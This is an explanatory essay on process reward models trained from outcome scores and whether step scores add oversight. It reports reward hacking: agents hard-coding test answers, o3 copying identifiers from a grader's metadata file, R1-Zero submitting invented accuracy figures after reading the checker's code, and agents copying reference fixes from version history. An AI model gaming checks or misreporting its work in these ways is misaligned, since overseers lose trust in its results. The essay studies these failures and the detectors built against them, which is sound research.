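# Step-by-step rewards learned from outcome scores, and whether they add oversight

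## Outcome judges, step scores and value functions

In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI system attempt a task, score what it produces, and adjust it so that the behaviour behind high scores becomes more likely. Language models that solve problems in writing are usually scored only once, at the end. The outcome judge is whatever produces that score. It can be a program that compares the last line of a solution with the known answer, a suite of tests for code, a human grader, or a second model trained to predict human grades.

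A solution may run to dozens of steps, and a single score of 0 at the end doesn't show where it went wrong. Researchers have therefore built process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. People who can grade mathematics line by line are expensive, so many PRMs learn from labels that developers compute from the outcome judge's scores. Training with such a PRM provides feedback on each step. Whether that feedback amounts to supervision of how the work was done depends on what a step's score represents. Explaining this precisely requires a few terms from reinforcement learning.

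### Text as a sequence of decisions

The theory describes an agent that moves through states by taking actions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a study from DeepMind, fitted written reasoning into this scheme in a way that later work on step scores has kept. Each step of the solution is an action. The state is the problem together with the steps written so far, or the prefix for short. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, spell out two details. A simple rule, such as a cut at every line break, divides the text into steps. And the transitions are deterministic: put step $a$ after prefix $s$ and the next prefix $s'$ is just the two joined together, with no dice and no outside world in between. (Some authors cut finer and treat each token, the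 word fragment that a language model emits at one go, as an action. The definitions stay the same.)

The policy, written $\pi$, is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next step a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. After step $t$ the policy receives a reward $r_t$. The return from step $t$ onward is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The textbook definition of return multiplies later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less, but work on reasoning usually sets that factor to 1. When the outcome judge supplies the only reward, every $r_t$ before the last is zero, and the return from any point in the text is the final score, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

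Three further quantities follow, which Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, define for language models in the standard way. The value function $V^\pi$ is the return to expect from a prefix if the policy finishes the work from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s]$$

The action-value $Q^\pi$ is the same expectation once the policy has committed itself to a particular next step:

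$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s \text{ followed by } a]$$

The advantage $A^\pi$ is the difference between them, that is, how much the step raises or lowers the expected final score:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, these definitions become very concrete. The value of a prefix is the probability that the policy, starting there, reaches an answer that the judge accepts. Adding a step earns nothing by itself and leads to exactly one new prefix, so $Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s')$ and the advantage is a plain difference of two success probabilities:

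$$A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)$$

The values of neighbouring prefixes must also be consistent with each other. Sun and colleagues write this as $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V^\pi(s')$, which means the value of a prefix is the average of the values one step further on, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each step. The advantages at any prefix, weighted in the same way, therefore average to zero, and each one measures only how much better or worse a step is than what this policy would typically have written in its place.

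The superscript $\pi$ matters because the value of a prefix depends on which model finishes the solution. A muddled opening might have a value of 0.9 if a strong model finishes it and 0.1 if a weak one does.

A critic is a learned model of the value function. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, fits a critic alongside the policy and uses its predictions to estimate advantages. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many developers of reasoning models have adopted, does without one. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and turns each final score $r_i$ into

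$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and then, in its outcome-only form, gives that one number to every token of solution $i$. Suppose four solutions out of eight are right. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so every token of a right solution gets +1 and every token of a wrong one gets −1. Bad steps in a solution that came out right earn the same credit as the good ones, and good steps in a failed solution take the same blame as the step that sank it. Over many samples much of this washes out, and Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the gradients flowing between positions in the text already carry something like value information without any critic. Still, working out which steps caused the result (credit assignment) is the job for which people first wanted step scores.

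### Supervising outcomes, supervising process

A second motive was safety. Outcome supervision scores a system on its results, while process supervision scores each step on its own merits, regardless of the result. Their scores differ when a bad method yields a good result, which happens even in children's arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained on final answers alone. In the problem, someone goes out three times a day and changes masks twice on each outing, and the model must find how many masks they use in two days. The model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that there are 2 days in a day, and multiplied to get 12. An answer checker gives this solution a perfect score because 12 is correct.

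Uesato and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and paid people to check the reasoning. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. Their rates of wrong final answers were nearly the same, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with right answers, though, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. The gap is less firm than these averages suggest, because the raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when both raters had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% when one objection was enough. The direction is still what one would expect, since training on final answers alone discourages faulty steps only insofar as they tend to produce wrong answers.

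Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought had made the general case for supervising process a few months earlier, in April 2022. They presented it as a restatement of known ideas, gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, and offered two reasons for supervising process.

Outcomes may be unavailable. A developer who wants help with forecasts over decades, government policy, or AI safety research cannot collect thousands of examples of how such work turned out. People do sometimes trust such work, because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the modules, although they had not watched a long series of similar telescopes unfold.

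Outcome measures can also be gamed. Nobody knows how to specify a long-term goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers use proxies, which do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that sufficiently capable systems will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work.

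Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. Such an assistant can gain by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant can still nudge them, but the resulting change in their later preferences no longer affects the reward for the nudge, so training does not select for nudging.

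Process supervision also has drawbacks. It needs someone who understands the task well enough to judge each step. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a developer can optimise for power consumption and area without a theory of good layouts, but would need detailed expertise to grade each design decision. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. A reader of Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raised an economic objection: whoever maintains a process-based system will face strong pressure to tune the whole system for the final metric. Stuhlmüller and Byun had largely granted this in the essay, since such tuning almost always improves results on any one metric, but it damages the independent meaning of the parts.

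Both of the essay's reasons depend on a condition, "if we don't need to look at outcomes". One of its examples of *outcome* supervision is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind with a component that assigns a value to every position on the board. Scoring every position is about as fine-grained as feedback can get, but Stuhlmüller and Byun still class the system as outcome-based because its developers optimise all the components together for winning. So in their view, whether a system's process is supervised depends on where its scores come from, not on how many points in the process receive one.

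### Making step labels without people

Some groups have had people label each step, but this is slow, and for hard mathematics the labelers need real skill. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an automatic method that many later step scorers use in some form. The paper defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs have used to estimate how good a position is by playing on from it many times and seeing who wins.

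The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer and a solution cut into steps. Stop after the first step. Hand the prefix to a language model, which Wang and colleagues call the completer, and sample $N$ completions, or rollouts, each running to a final answer $a_j$. Compare every $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. Then go back, stop after the second step, and do it all again, and so on to the end of the solution. Each prefix now has $N$ verdicts from the answer checker, and there are two ways to boil them down to a label. The soft label is the fraction that succeeded:

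$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 if none did. In the last stage, a new model learns to predict the label from the prefix through ordinary supervised training. After that, it needs neither rollouts nor the known answer, and developers can run it on new problems or use it to assign rewards during training.

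Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection, using eight rollouts per prefix. A ten-step solution therefore requires eighty completions, and they list the amount of computation among the method's limitations, along with noise in the labels. They trained their published scorer on hard labels because, with only two possible labels, an ordinary language model could emit one of two special tokens without any change to its architecture. They saw no substantial difference in performance between scorers trained on the two kinds of label.

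They also marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts per prefix and a large completer, the hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time. With more rollouts the agreement got *worse*, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. A little probability explains the difference. If the true chance of success from a prefix is $p$, the hard label comes out as 1 with probability

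$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a prefix is so damaged that only one in twenty completions reaches the right answer, it gets a hard label of 1 about a third of the time with eight rollouts and about 96% of the time with sixty-four. More rollouts make the soft label a more precise estimate of $p$, but they turn the hard label into a different and much more lenient test of whether the right answer can still be reached at all.

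An older method takes less compute because it needs no rollouts from intermediate points. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a model to predict that label after every token. They remark that the result "can be viewed as a token-level value function". It learned more slowly than a model that predicted only at the end of the solution, but eventually outperformed it. Researchers now usually call such a model an outcome reward model (ORM), a name that Uesato and colleagues introduced. The name is a little misleading, since an ORM can produce a score at every point in the text.

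It may seem odd that the final score could be a sensible label for an opening step. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a short proof that it is. Let $x$ be a prefix that several sampled solutions share, let $y_i$ be the final score of the $i$-th of them, and let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction. Training minimises the squared error

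$$\sum_i \left(f(x) - y_i\right)^2$$

Set the derivative with respect to $f(x)$ to zero and the best prediction turns out to be the mean of the $y_i$, which is the share of solutions passing through $x$ that ended in a right answer. Each individual label may be wildly off. An excellent first step gets a 0 whenever the policy later bungles the sum. The average is still the success probability, and the average is what the training objective rewards. (The cross-entropy loss that other groups use has the same minimum.)

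In practice, prefixes rarely repeat. Two solutions may open with the same sentence, but by the fourth step nearly every text is unique, so the training data has only one label for it, a 0 or a 1, and the model has to average across similar prefixes instead. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes that copying the final score makes better use of data, while rollouts give more accurate estimates.

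### Four prefixes and their values

For example, a policy writes a three-step solution to a problem, and the answer checker gives it a final score of 1. The developers then use the same policy to sample eight rollouts from the problem alone and eight more from the prefix ending at each step.

| Prefix | Rollouts accepted | Soft label | Change in soft label | Hard label | Final score as label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
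| Problem only | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | | 1 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | +0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The soft labels estimate the value function. Each rollout from a prefix $s$ ends in a score of 0 or 1, and its expected score is $V^\pi(s)$ by definition, so the average of eight rollouts also has expected value $V^\pi(s)$. The changes from row to row therefore estimate each step's advantage. (A developer who uses these changes as rewards is doing potential-based shaping, which has a well-developed theory.) Both columns on the right are flat, so neither shows the dip after step 2. The hard label misses it because the label is the same for two successes out of eight as for eight. The copied final score is the same for every step in a solution, so a model that learns from copied scores will find the dip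 only if other solutions with similar second steps tended to fail.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, is largest when $p$ is near one half. With eight rollouts, it is about 0.18 there. The apparent gain from step 1 is therefore hardly bigger than the noise. The fall after step 2 is more than twice its standard error and probably real. Even the 8 of 8 in the last row is uncertain, since a prefix with a true value of 0.9 would produce it about two times in five. Treating the four fractions as exact makes the credit arithmetic easier to follow, and the logic does not depend on the noise.

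Two successes in eight rollouts don't show whether step 2 is wrong. The step may contain a slip that two of the rollouts corrected, or it may be correct but switch to a method that this policy usually gets wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, treat both possibilities as sources of error in rollout labels, because a completer can raise a wrong step's label by correcting it later or lower a correct step's label by making mistakes afterwards. They object that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not depend on which completer finishes the solution, as rollout labels do. With a stronger completer, the 2 of 8 might become 7 of 8 even though step 2 is unchanged.

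A low score for a correct step that the policy cannot follow up is accurate as an estimate of $V^\pi$, but an error if the label is meant to show whether the step is correct. Part of the trouble is that the literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) for two different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the name for models that predict whether a step is correct, and notes that other papers apply it to models that behave like value functions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the Qwen family of step scorers, makes the same distinction and observes that training a PRM on rollout labels brings in the principles of a value model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), a survey of the field, sorts labelling methods by whether they capture value or correctness, and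 adds that a logically correct step need not make a right answer more likely.

The distinction determines what step scores can measure when they come from a critic or PRM whose labels all derive from the outcome judge's scores (an outcome-trained scorer, for short). Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ORM training does not capture reasoning errors, since the final answer alone determines the label. The same is true of the labels in the table. To produce them, the answer checker read only the last lines of thirty-two completions and never read step 2. If the checker tended to miss some kind of error, such as reaching the right number by way of two days in a day, each completion it wrongly accepted would have counted as a success and raised the value of the steps leading there.

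But the scorer trained on these labels differs from the checker. It takes the whole prefix as input, including the steps, and must predict the verdict from that text. Is its score for step 2 then an independent assessment of the work, or an early prediction of the judge's verdict?

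## What it would take for a step score to add oversight

People can mean at least four things when they say that step scores "add oversight", and what it would take depends partly on which one they mean. Suppose a coding agent's outcome judge is a test suite that runs once, when the agent declares the job finished. After each of the agent's steps, a scorer trained on past results predicts whether the finished program will pass.

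In the most ambitious sense, a step score adds oversight if it provides new information about what is acceptable. For example, if no test checks whether the user's backups survive, a step score would add oversight by marking down the command that deletes them.

In a weaker sense, a step score adds oversight if it involves more queries to the same judge. With eight rollouts from a half-written program, the test suite runs eight times, compared with once for the original attempt, and the extra runs may show that the attempt passed by luck.

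A scorer can also give the same judgment as the outcome score earlier in the run. If the predicted chance of passing drops sharply at step 5 of 60, an operator can stop the run there, and training can penalize step 5 instead of spreading the penalty over all 60 steps.

Finally, a scorer can give a verdict where the judge is unavailable, for instance on a mathematics problem without an answer key. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write out a check of a solution, label its steps and give a verdict on the whole. They rewarded it only when the verdict matched the known outcome. Then they had it pick one of eight solutions to each test problem without seeing the key. Averaged over five problem collections, its picks were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.8% for majority voting (taking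 the most common answer) and 78.1% for a perfect picker. The same model had already reached 72.8% before this training, when simply asked to judge, so the outcome labels accounted for little of its lead over majority voting.

Such coverage can shrink. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty judges, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions got stronger.

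An outcome-trained scorer can supply extra queries, earlier warnings and wider coverage to some degree, and all three are worth having. They apply the judge's standard to more cases and at more moments. The dispute is about backups, specifically whether scores learned from a judge's verdicts can enforce a standard that the judge does not apply.

### The argument from premises

There is a short argument that they cannot, at least if the scorer is good at its job.

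1. Developers compute all of the scorer's labels from the outcome judge's scores.
2. The best possible predictor gives each prefix the judge's expected score.
3. To bring new information about what is acceptable, a step score must tell apart behaviours that the judge scores alike (or reverse an order that the judge gets wrong).

An exact predictor therefore brings none.

The premise about labels applies to every method described so far: soft labels, hard labels, copied final scores and the targets of a critic. Lambert points out that an ORM learns from a fixed set of labels, while a value function learns from the current policy's attempts. This difference affects whose chances of success the score describes, but not who judges success. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a survey with a proposed design, gives step scorers built from outcomes a separate name, "outcome-driven process-based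 reward models", and says they "remain inherently tied to outcome signals".

Yu and colleagues proved the premise about the best predictor for copied labels. The premise needs a small amendment for hard labels, because a scorer trained on them learns to predict $1-(1-p)^N$ instead of the success rate $p$. But this value depends only on $p$, so two prefixes with the same $p$ still get the same score.

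On the premise about new information, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why judges score different behaviours alike. A judge compresses everything people care about in a piece of work into one number, so many behaviours get the same number. The survey calls these groups of behaviours equivalence classes. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can be in the same class. An exact predictor of the judge's number has the same classes, so it can't distinguish behaviours that the judge scores alike.

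Information theory has a general result of this kind, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the standard that the developers care about (which behaviours are acceptable), $Y$ the collection of all the scores that the judge gave, and $Z$ the trained scorer. Take the texts that the judge scored as given. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So no method of averaging, subtracting or relabelling the judge's scores can yield more information about the standard than the scores held to begin with.

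The data-processing inequality compares the scorer with *all* the verdicts that went into it, including those on rollouts, so a scorer may well carry more information than the single final score of the run it is scoring. The inequality also doesn't cover usefulness. A completed sudoku contains no information that the printed puzzle lacked, but it is more helpful to someone who needs the number in the top right corner. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and shows that computation can create it, in violation of the data-processing inequality. Similarly, a thousand final scores may be enough to determine which opening moves tend to fail, yet be of little use to a training algorithm until a scorer turns them into a number per step.

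There is also the condition, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, states as "in the absence of additional information sources". Most of the serious objections are claims that an additional source exists.

### An honest repair and a cheat

An agent has to fix a bug, and a flawed test suite will judge the result. The agent has read the bug report and opened the faulty file. From here it nearly always attempts an honest repair, which passes 60% of the time, so the state is worth 0.60. It could also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. That approach passes 95% of the time. An exact scorer gives the step that begins the cheat the difference between the two values:

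$$0.95 - 0.60 = +0.35$$

The honest step gets nothing, since it leaves the agent with the same chances as before. And the credit shifts as the policy's habits change. If the policy cheats in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, the state is worth $0.60 + 0.35q$:

| Share of attempts that cheat | Value of the state | Credit for the honest step | Credit for the cheating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0 | +0.350 |
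| 10% | 0.635 | −0.035 | +0.315 |
| 50% | 0.775 | −0.175 | +0.175 |
| 90% | 0.915 | −0.315 | +0.035 |

By the bottom row the cheat is normal and earns little, while the honest repair takes a heavy penalty.

Training on final scores alone pushes in the same direction, only less efficiently. If one honest attempt is paired with one cheating attempt, only the cheating attempt passes in 38% of pairs (0.95 × 0.40), and only the honest one passes in 3%. In the other 59%, both get the same score, so the pair provides no training signal. The exact scorer rates the cheating attempt higher in every pair. It reflects the test suite's results earlier and with less noise, as its designers intended, but those results favour cheating.

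The scorer is informative here in the sense that it separates the two behaviours. If half of all attempts cheat, a single final score carries about 0.14 bits of information about whether the attempt behind it cheated, and one full bit would settle the question. The exact value carries the full bit, because it is 0.95 for a cheat and 0.60 for an honest repair. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because estimating the exact value takes a great many final scores. But the two values don't show that the cheat is unacceptable, and training favours it because its value is higher.

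A person with that knowledge can interpret the same scores in the opposite way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a detector that does something close to this. It cuts off a model's reasoning at various points, forces an answer at each, and estimates the expected reward. A model working honestly on a hard problem usually needs most of its reasoning to get a high reward, while a model with a shortcut can get one after a small fraction of it. In tests with loopholes planted in the prompt or in the reward model, the curve of reward against reasoning length identified cheating better than a monitor reading the written reasoning did. The researchers supplied the idea that early success is suspicious. If the curve were used as a reward instead, it would favour the shortcut.

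Now suppose the cheat is cruder, and some tests with unfamiliar inputs catch it 40% of the time. It then passes 60% of the time, the same as the honest repair. A prefix that commits the agent to the honest repair has the same value as one that commits it to the cheat, so an exact scorer gives them the same score. More rollouts won't separate them, and even a reader who knows what to look for can't tell them apart by their scores. To score them differently, the scorer would need information other than the test results.

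### How often real agents cheat and pass

The percentages in the example are invented, but agents do pass tests by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did so. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line, Python and file access on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the expected outputs and marked the work right or wrong. Separately, fixed rules checked the log of every command and file access for exploits.

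The share of evaluations with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, it rose to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models, though the Claude increases are too small to be statistically firm on their own. Success rates alone don't reveal these differences. OpenAI's o3 and Opus 4.5 had similar success rates, 87.9% and 88.5%, but their exploit rates were 11.8% and 0%.

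Two of Thaman's cases show different ways a judge can fall short. In one, the agent had to filter a 50-megabyte log and list certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. An o3 run came across a metadata file meant for the grader that already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two calls. The answer was correct, so even a perfect answer checker would have given it full marks. The fault lay entirely in how the agent got the answer. In the other case, the task was to train and evaluate a statistical model. R1-Zero read the submission checker's code, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The submission passed every check in that code, and only recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

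Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no misses. Thaman still treats the exploit rates as lower bounds, because the rules can miss exploits nobody anticipated.

The models in that benchmark are now old. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs by newer ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, they confirmed deliberate exploits on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For later models, the figure fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to none of 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Often the agent had found the reference solution in the project's version history. These percentages aren't comparable with Thaman's, because they count only tasks that the models passed,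 a task counts if any passing attempt cheated, and Luo and colleagues did not equalise the models' access to the version history or the internet. The drop between generations is good news about the models, but it isn't evidence that the tests got better at telling a copied fix from an original one.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A natural objection to the whole argument is that developers build every scorer from a language model already trained on a huge amount of human writing, including code reviews, corrected proofs and many complaints about cheating. Such a model could recognise hard-coded test answers as cheating without any labels that mark them as such.

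The objection is right that starting weights matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports training reward models from different base models with identical data and settings. Value biases that it traced to the base models survived the training. Identical labels produced different scorers, so something other than the labels must have partly influenced their scores. This breaks the condition of the data-processing inequality, because the scorer depends on human standards through pretraining as well as through the judge's scores.

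Research on weak-to-strong generalization offers more support. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment that started this research, in which Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model of GPT-4's level on labels from a model of GPT-2's level. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the gap between the two. Perhaps a scorer can likewise surpass the weak judge it learns from.

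*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* reviews explanations for how the student does so, including heavier regularization, which limits how closely the student can fit the labels, and stopping its training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Both leave the student an inexact copy of its teacher. The argument from premises concerns an *exact* predictor, so this evidence doesn't contradict it. When a scorer marks down a cheat that usually passes the tests, the low score counts as an error under its training loss, and training on enough examples of that cheat will remove it.

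So pretrained knowledge can influence the scorer most where labels are scarce. If the training data contain no hard-coded answers, the loss doesn't constrain how the scorer rates them, and those ratings come from its starting weights. That could be valuable early on, but reinforcement learning tends to supply the missing examples. Once the policy discovers hard-coding, passing runs with hard-coded answers accumulate, and if the developers keep updating the scorer on fresh runs, it learns to predict that such runs pass.

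There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises work in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in its own statistical model, that briefly training a base model on weak labels does not produce an estimator that converges on the truth as data accumulate. The base model and the labels are both biased, and combining them does not generally cancel the biases.

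Fan and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask when predicting outcomes *forces* a scorer to attend to the steps. Their scorer reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Let $T$ be that written reasoning, $C$ the true labels of the steps, $D$ the true outcome, $E$ what the model has worked out internally before it starts to write, and $P_e$ its rate of wrong verdicts. They prove that

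$$I(T;C \mid E) \;\ge\; H(D \mid E) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid C,E)$$

$H$ is entropy, or remaining uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$. The left side is the information that the reasoning must contain about the steps. It has to be large if the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the verdicts are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. Mathematics often meets these conditions, and the training made the scorers much better at finding wrong steps in it. The gains were smaller on tasks for tool-using agents, where success depends less directly on whether each step is valid.

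The inequality holds for any kind of step label, so $C$ can also stand for whether each step is honest. If honest and dishonest work pass equally often, and nothing else links honesty to the verdict, then knowing $C$ removes none of the uncertainty about $D$. The last term cancels the first, and the bound guarantees nothing. If honest work passes 60% of the time and dishonest work 95%, the bound can be positive, because cheating helps to predict the outcome. A scorer that reasons in writing then has an incentive to notice the cheat and predict a pass because of it. Someone reading the reasoning might learn a lot, but the verdict would still favour the cheat.

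Pretrained knowledge can also enter through the labels themselves. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without most or all of the rollouts and look at the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to possible answers. For a problem $q$, a step $s_i$, the correct answer $A$ and $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$, the label before rescaling is

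$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q,s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}$$

A step scores well if it makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method needs 98% fewer generated tokens than rollouts. The premise that all labels come from the judge's scores no longer strictly holds, because every label now also depends on a pretrained model's probabilities. But the labels still measure much the same thing, so a step that copied the correct answer out of a leaked file would score well.

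### Random noise and systematic error

Judges also make mistakes at random, and a scorer that averages many verdicts can be more reliable than any one of them. This is a real improvement, and Gupta and Joshi's synthesis contains the mathematics for it. Suppose the judge accepts wrong work with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right work with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what the work looks like. If $p^*(s)$ is the true chance of a correct result from prefix $s$, the expected score is

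$$V(s) = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p^*(s)$$

Subtracting the values of two neighbouring prefixes cancels the added $\rho^+$ term. With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a step that truly raises the chance of success by 0.20 gets a credit of 0.14. Every other step's credit shrinks by the same factor, so good steps still get more credit than bad ones. Experiments broadly support the idea that policies can learn despite such noise. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, developers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of the questions, so the tolerance varies.

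Many of a judge's errors depend on the work, however. The general formula is

$$V(s) = p^*(s) + P(\text{wrong but accepted} \mid s) - P(\text{right but rejected} \mid s)$$

and averaging more rollouts only estimates this sum more precisely, errors included. A test suite that overlooks a bug today will overlook it tomorrow. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whose title might seem to settle the matter, tested what happens when developers flip test results at random and draw the flips afresh each time a problem comes up. It states that these controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

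Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did model them. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise perfect answer checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Then they made the checker accept any output containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly kept calculating properly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than it did with an error-free checker. When the word was "python", they learned to write something resembling a Python program with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

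Egashira and colleagues used no step scorer, but an exact one would have given all the credit to the step containing the word "python". Once that word appears in the text, the checker will accept the result whatever follows, so the value of the prefix rises to exactly 1. Every later step has an advantage of zero, whether its arithmetic is right or wrong.

### Fresh verdicts from rollouts

One could also object that rollouts do more than redistribute an existing score, because they give the judge new work to score, which may reveal errors it missed in the original. For example, a solution might have a sign error in step 2 that a second sign error in step 5 cancels, so the answer is right and the final score is 1. Rollouts from the end of step 2 will seldom repeat the second error, so most of them will fail, and the resulting drop in the prefix's value reveals the first error, which the original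 score did not reflect.

This is a good argument for rollouts, and it shows why premise 3 has to refer to expected scores. Two solutions can get the same score once and still differ in how often their continuations succeed. But rollouts do not help with a fault that survives into every continuation. In Uesato and colleagues' mask problem, a rollout that starts just after the "2 days in a day" slip already has the right factor and will probably reach 12 as well. Similarly, once the leaked identifiers in Thaman's log task are in the output file, nearly any way of finishing the job passes.

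Rollouts on the same problem are also not fully independent. Gupta and Joshi report a study of rule-based answer checkers in which the checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at a problem, though some of that correlation may reflect how hard the problem was. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, averaging eight attempts with that correlation reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

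### Judges that read the whole transcript

So far we have assumed that the outcome judge looks only at results. It can instead read the full record of what the agent did and base its one final score on that. A step scorer trained on those final scores can penalise misconduct, even though its labels still come entirely from an outcome judge.

Luo and colleagues built a judge of this sort for their audit, but used it only to examine finished runs, not for training. A scan flags suspicious commands, such as searches through a project's version history. A language model then reads the transcript with the flags, the test results and the submitted work, and decides whether the agent earned its pass. A second model tries to overturn the decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The judge gave different labels to some runs that the tests had scored alike.

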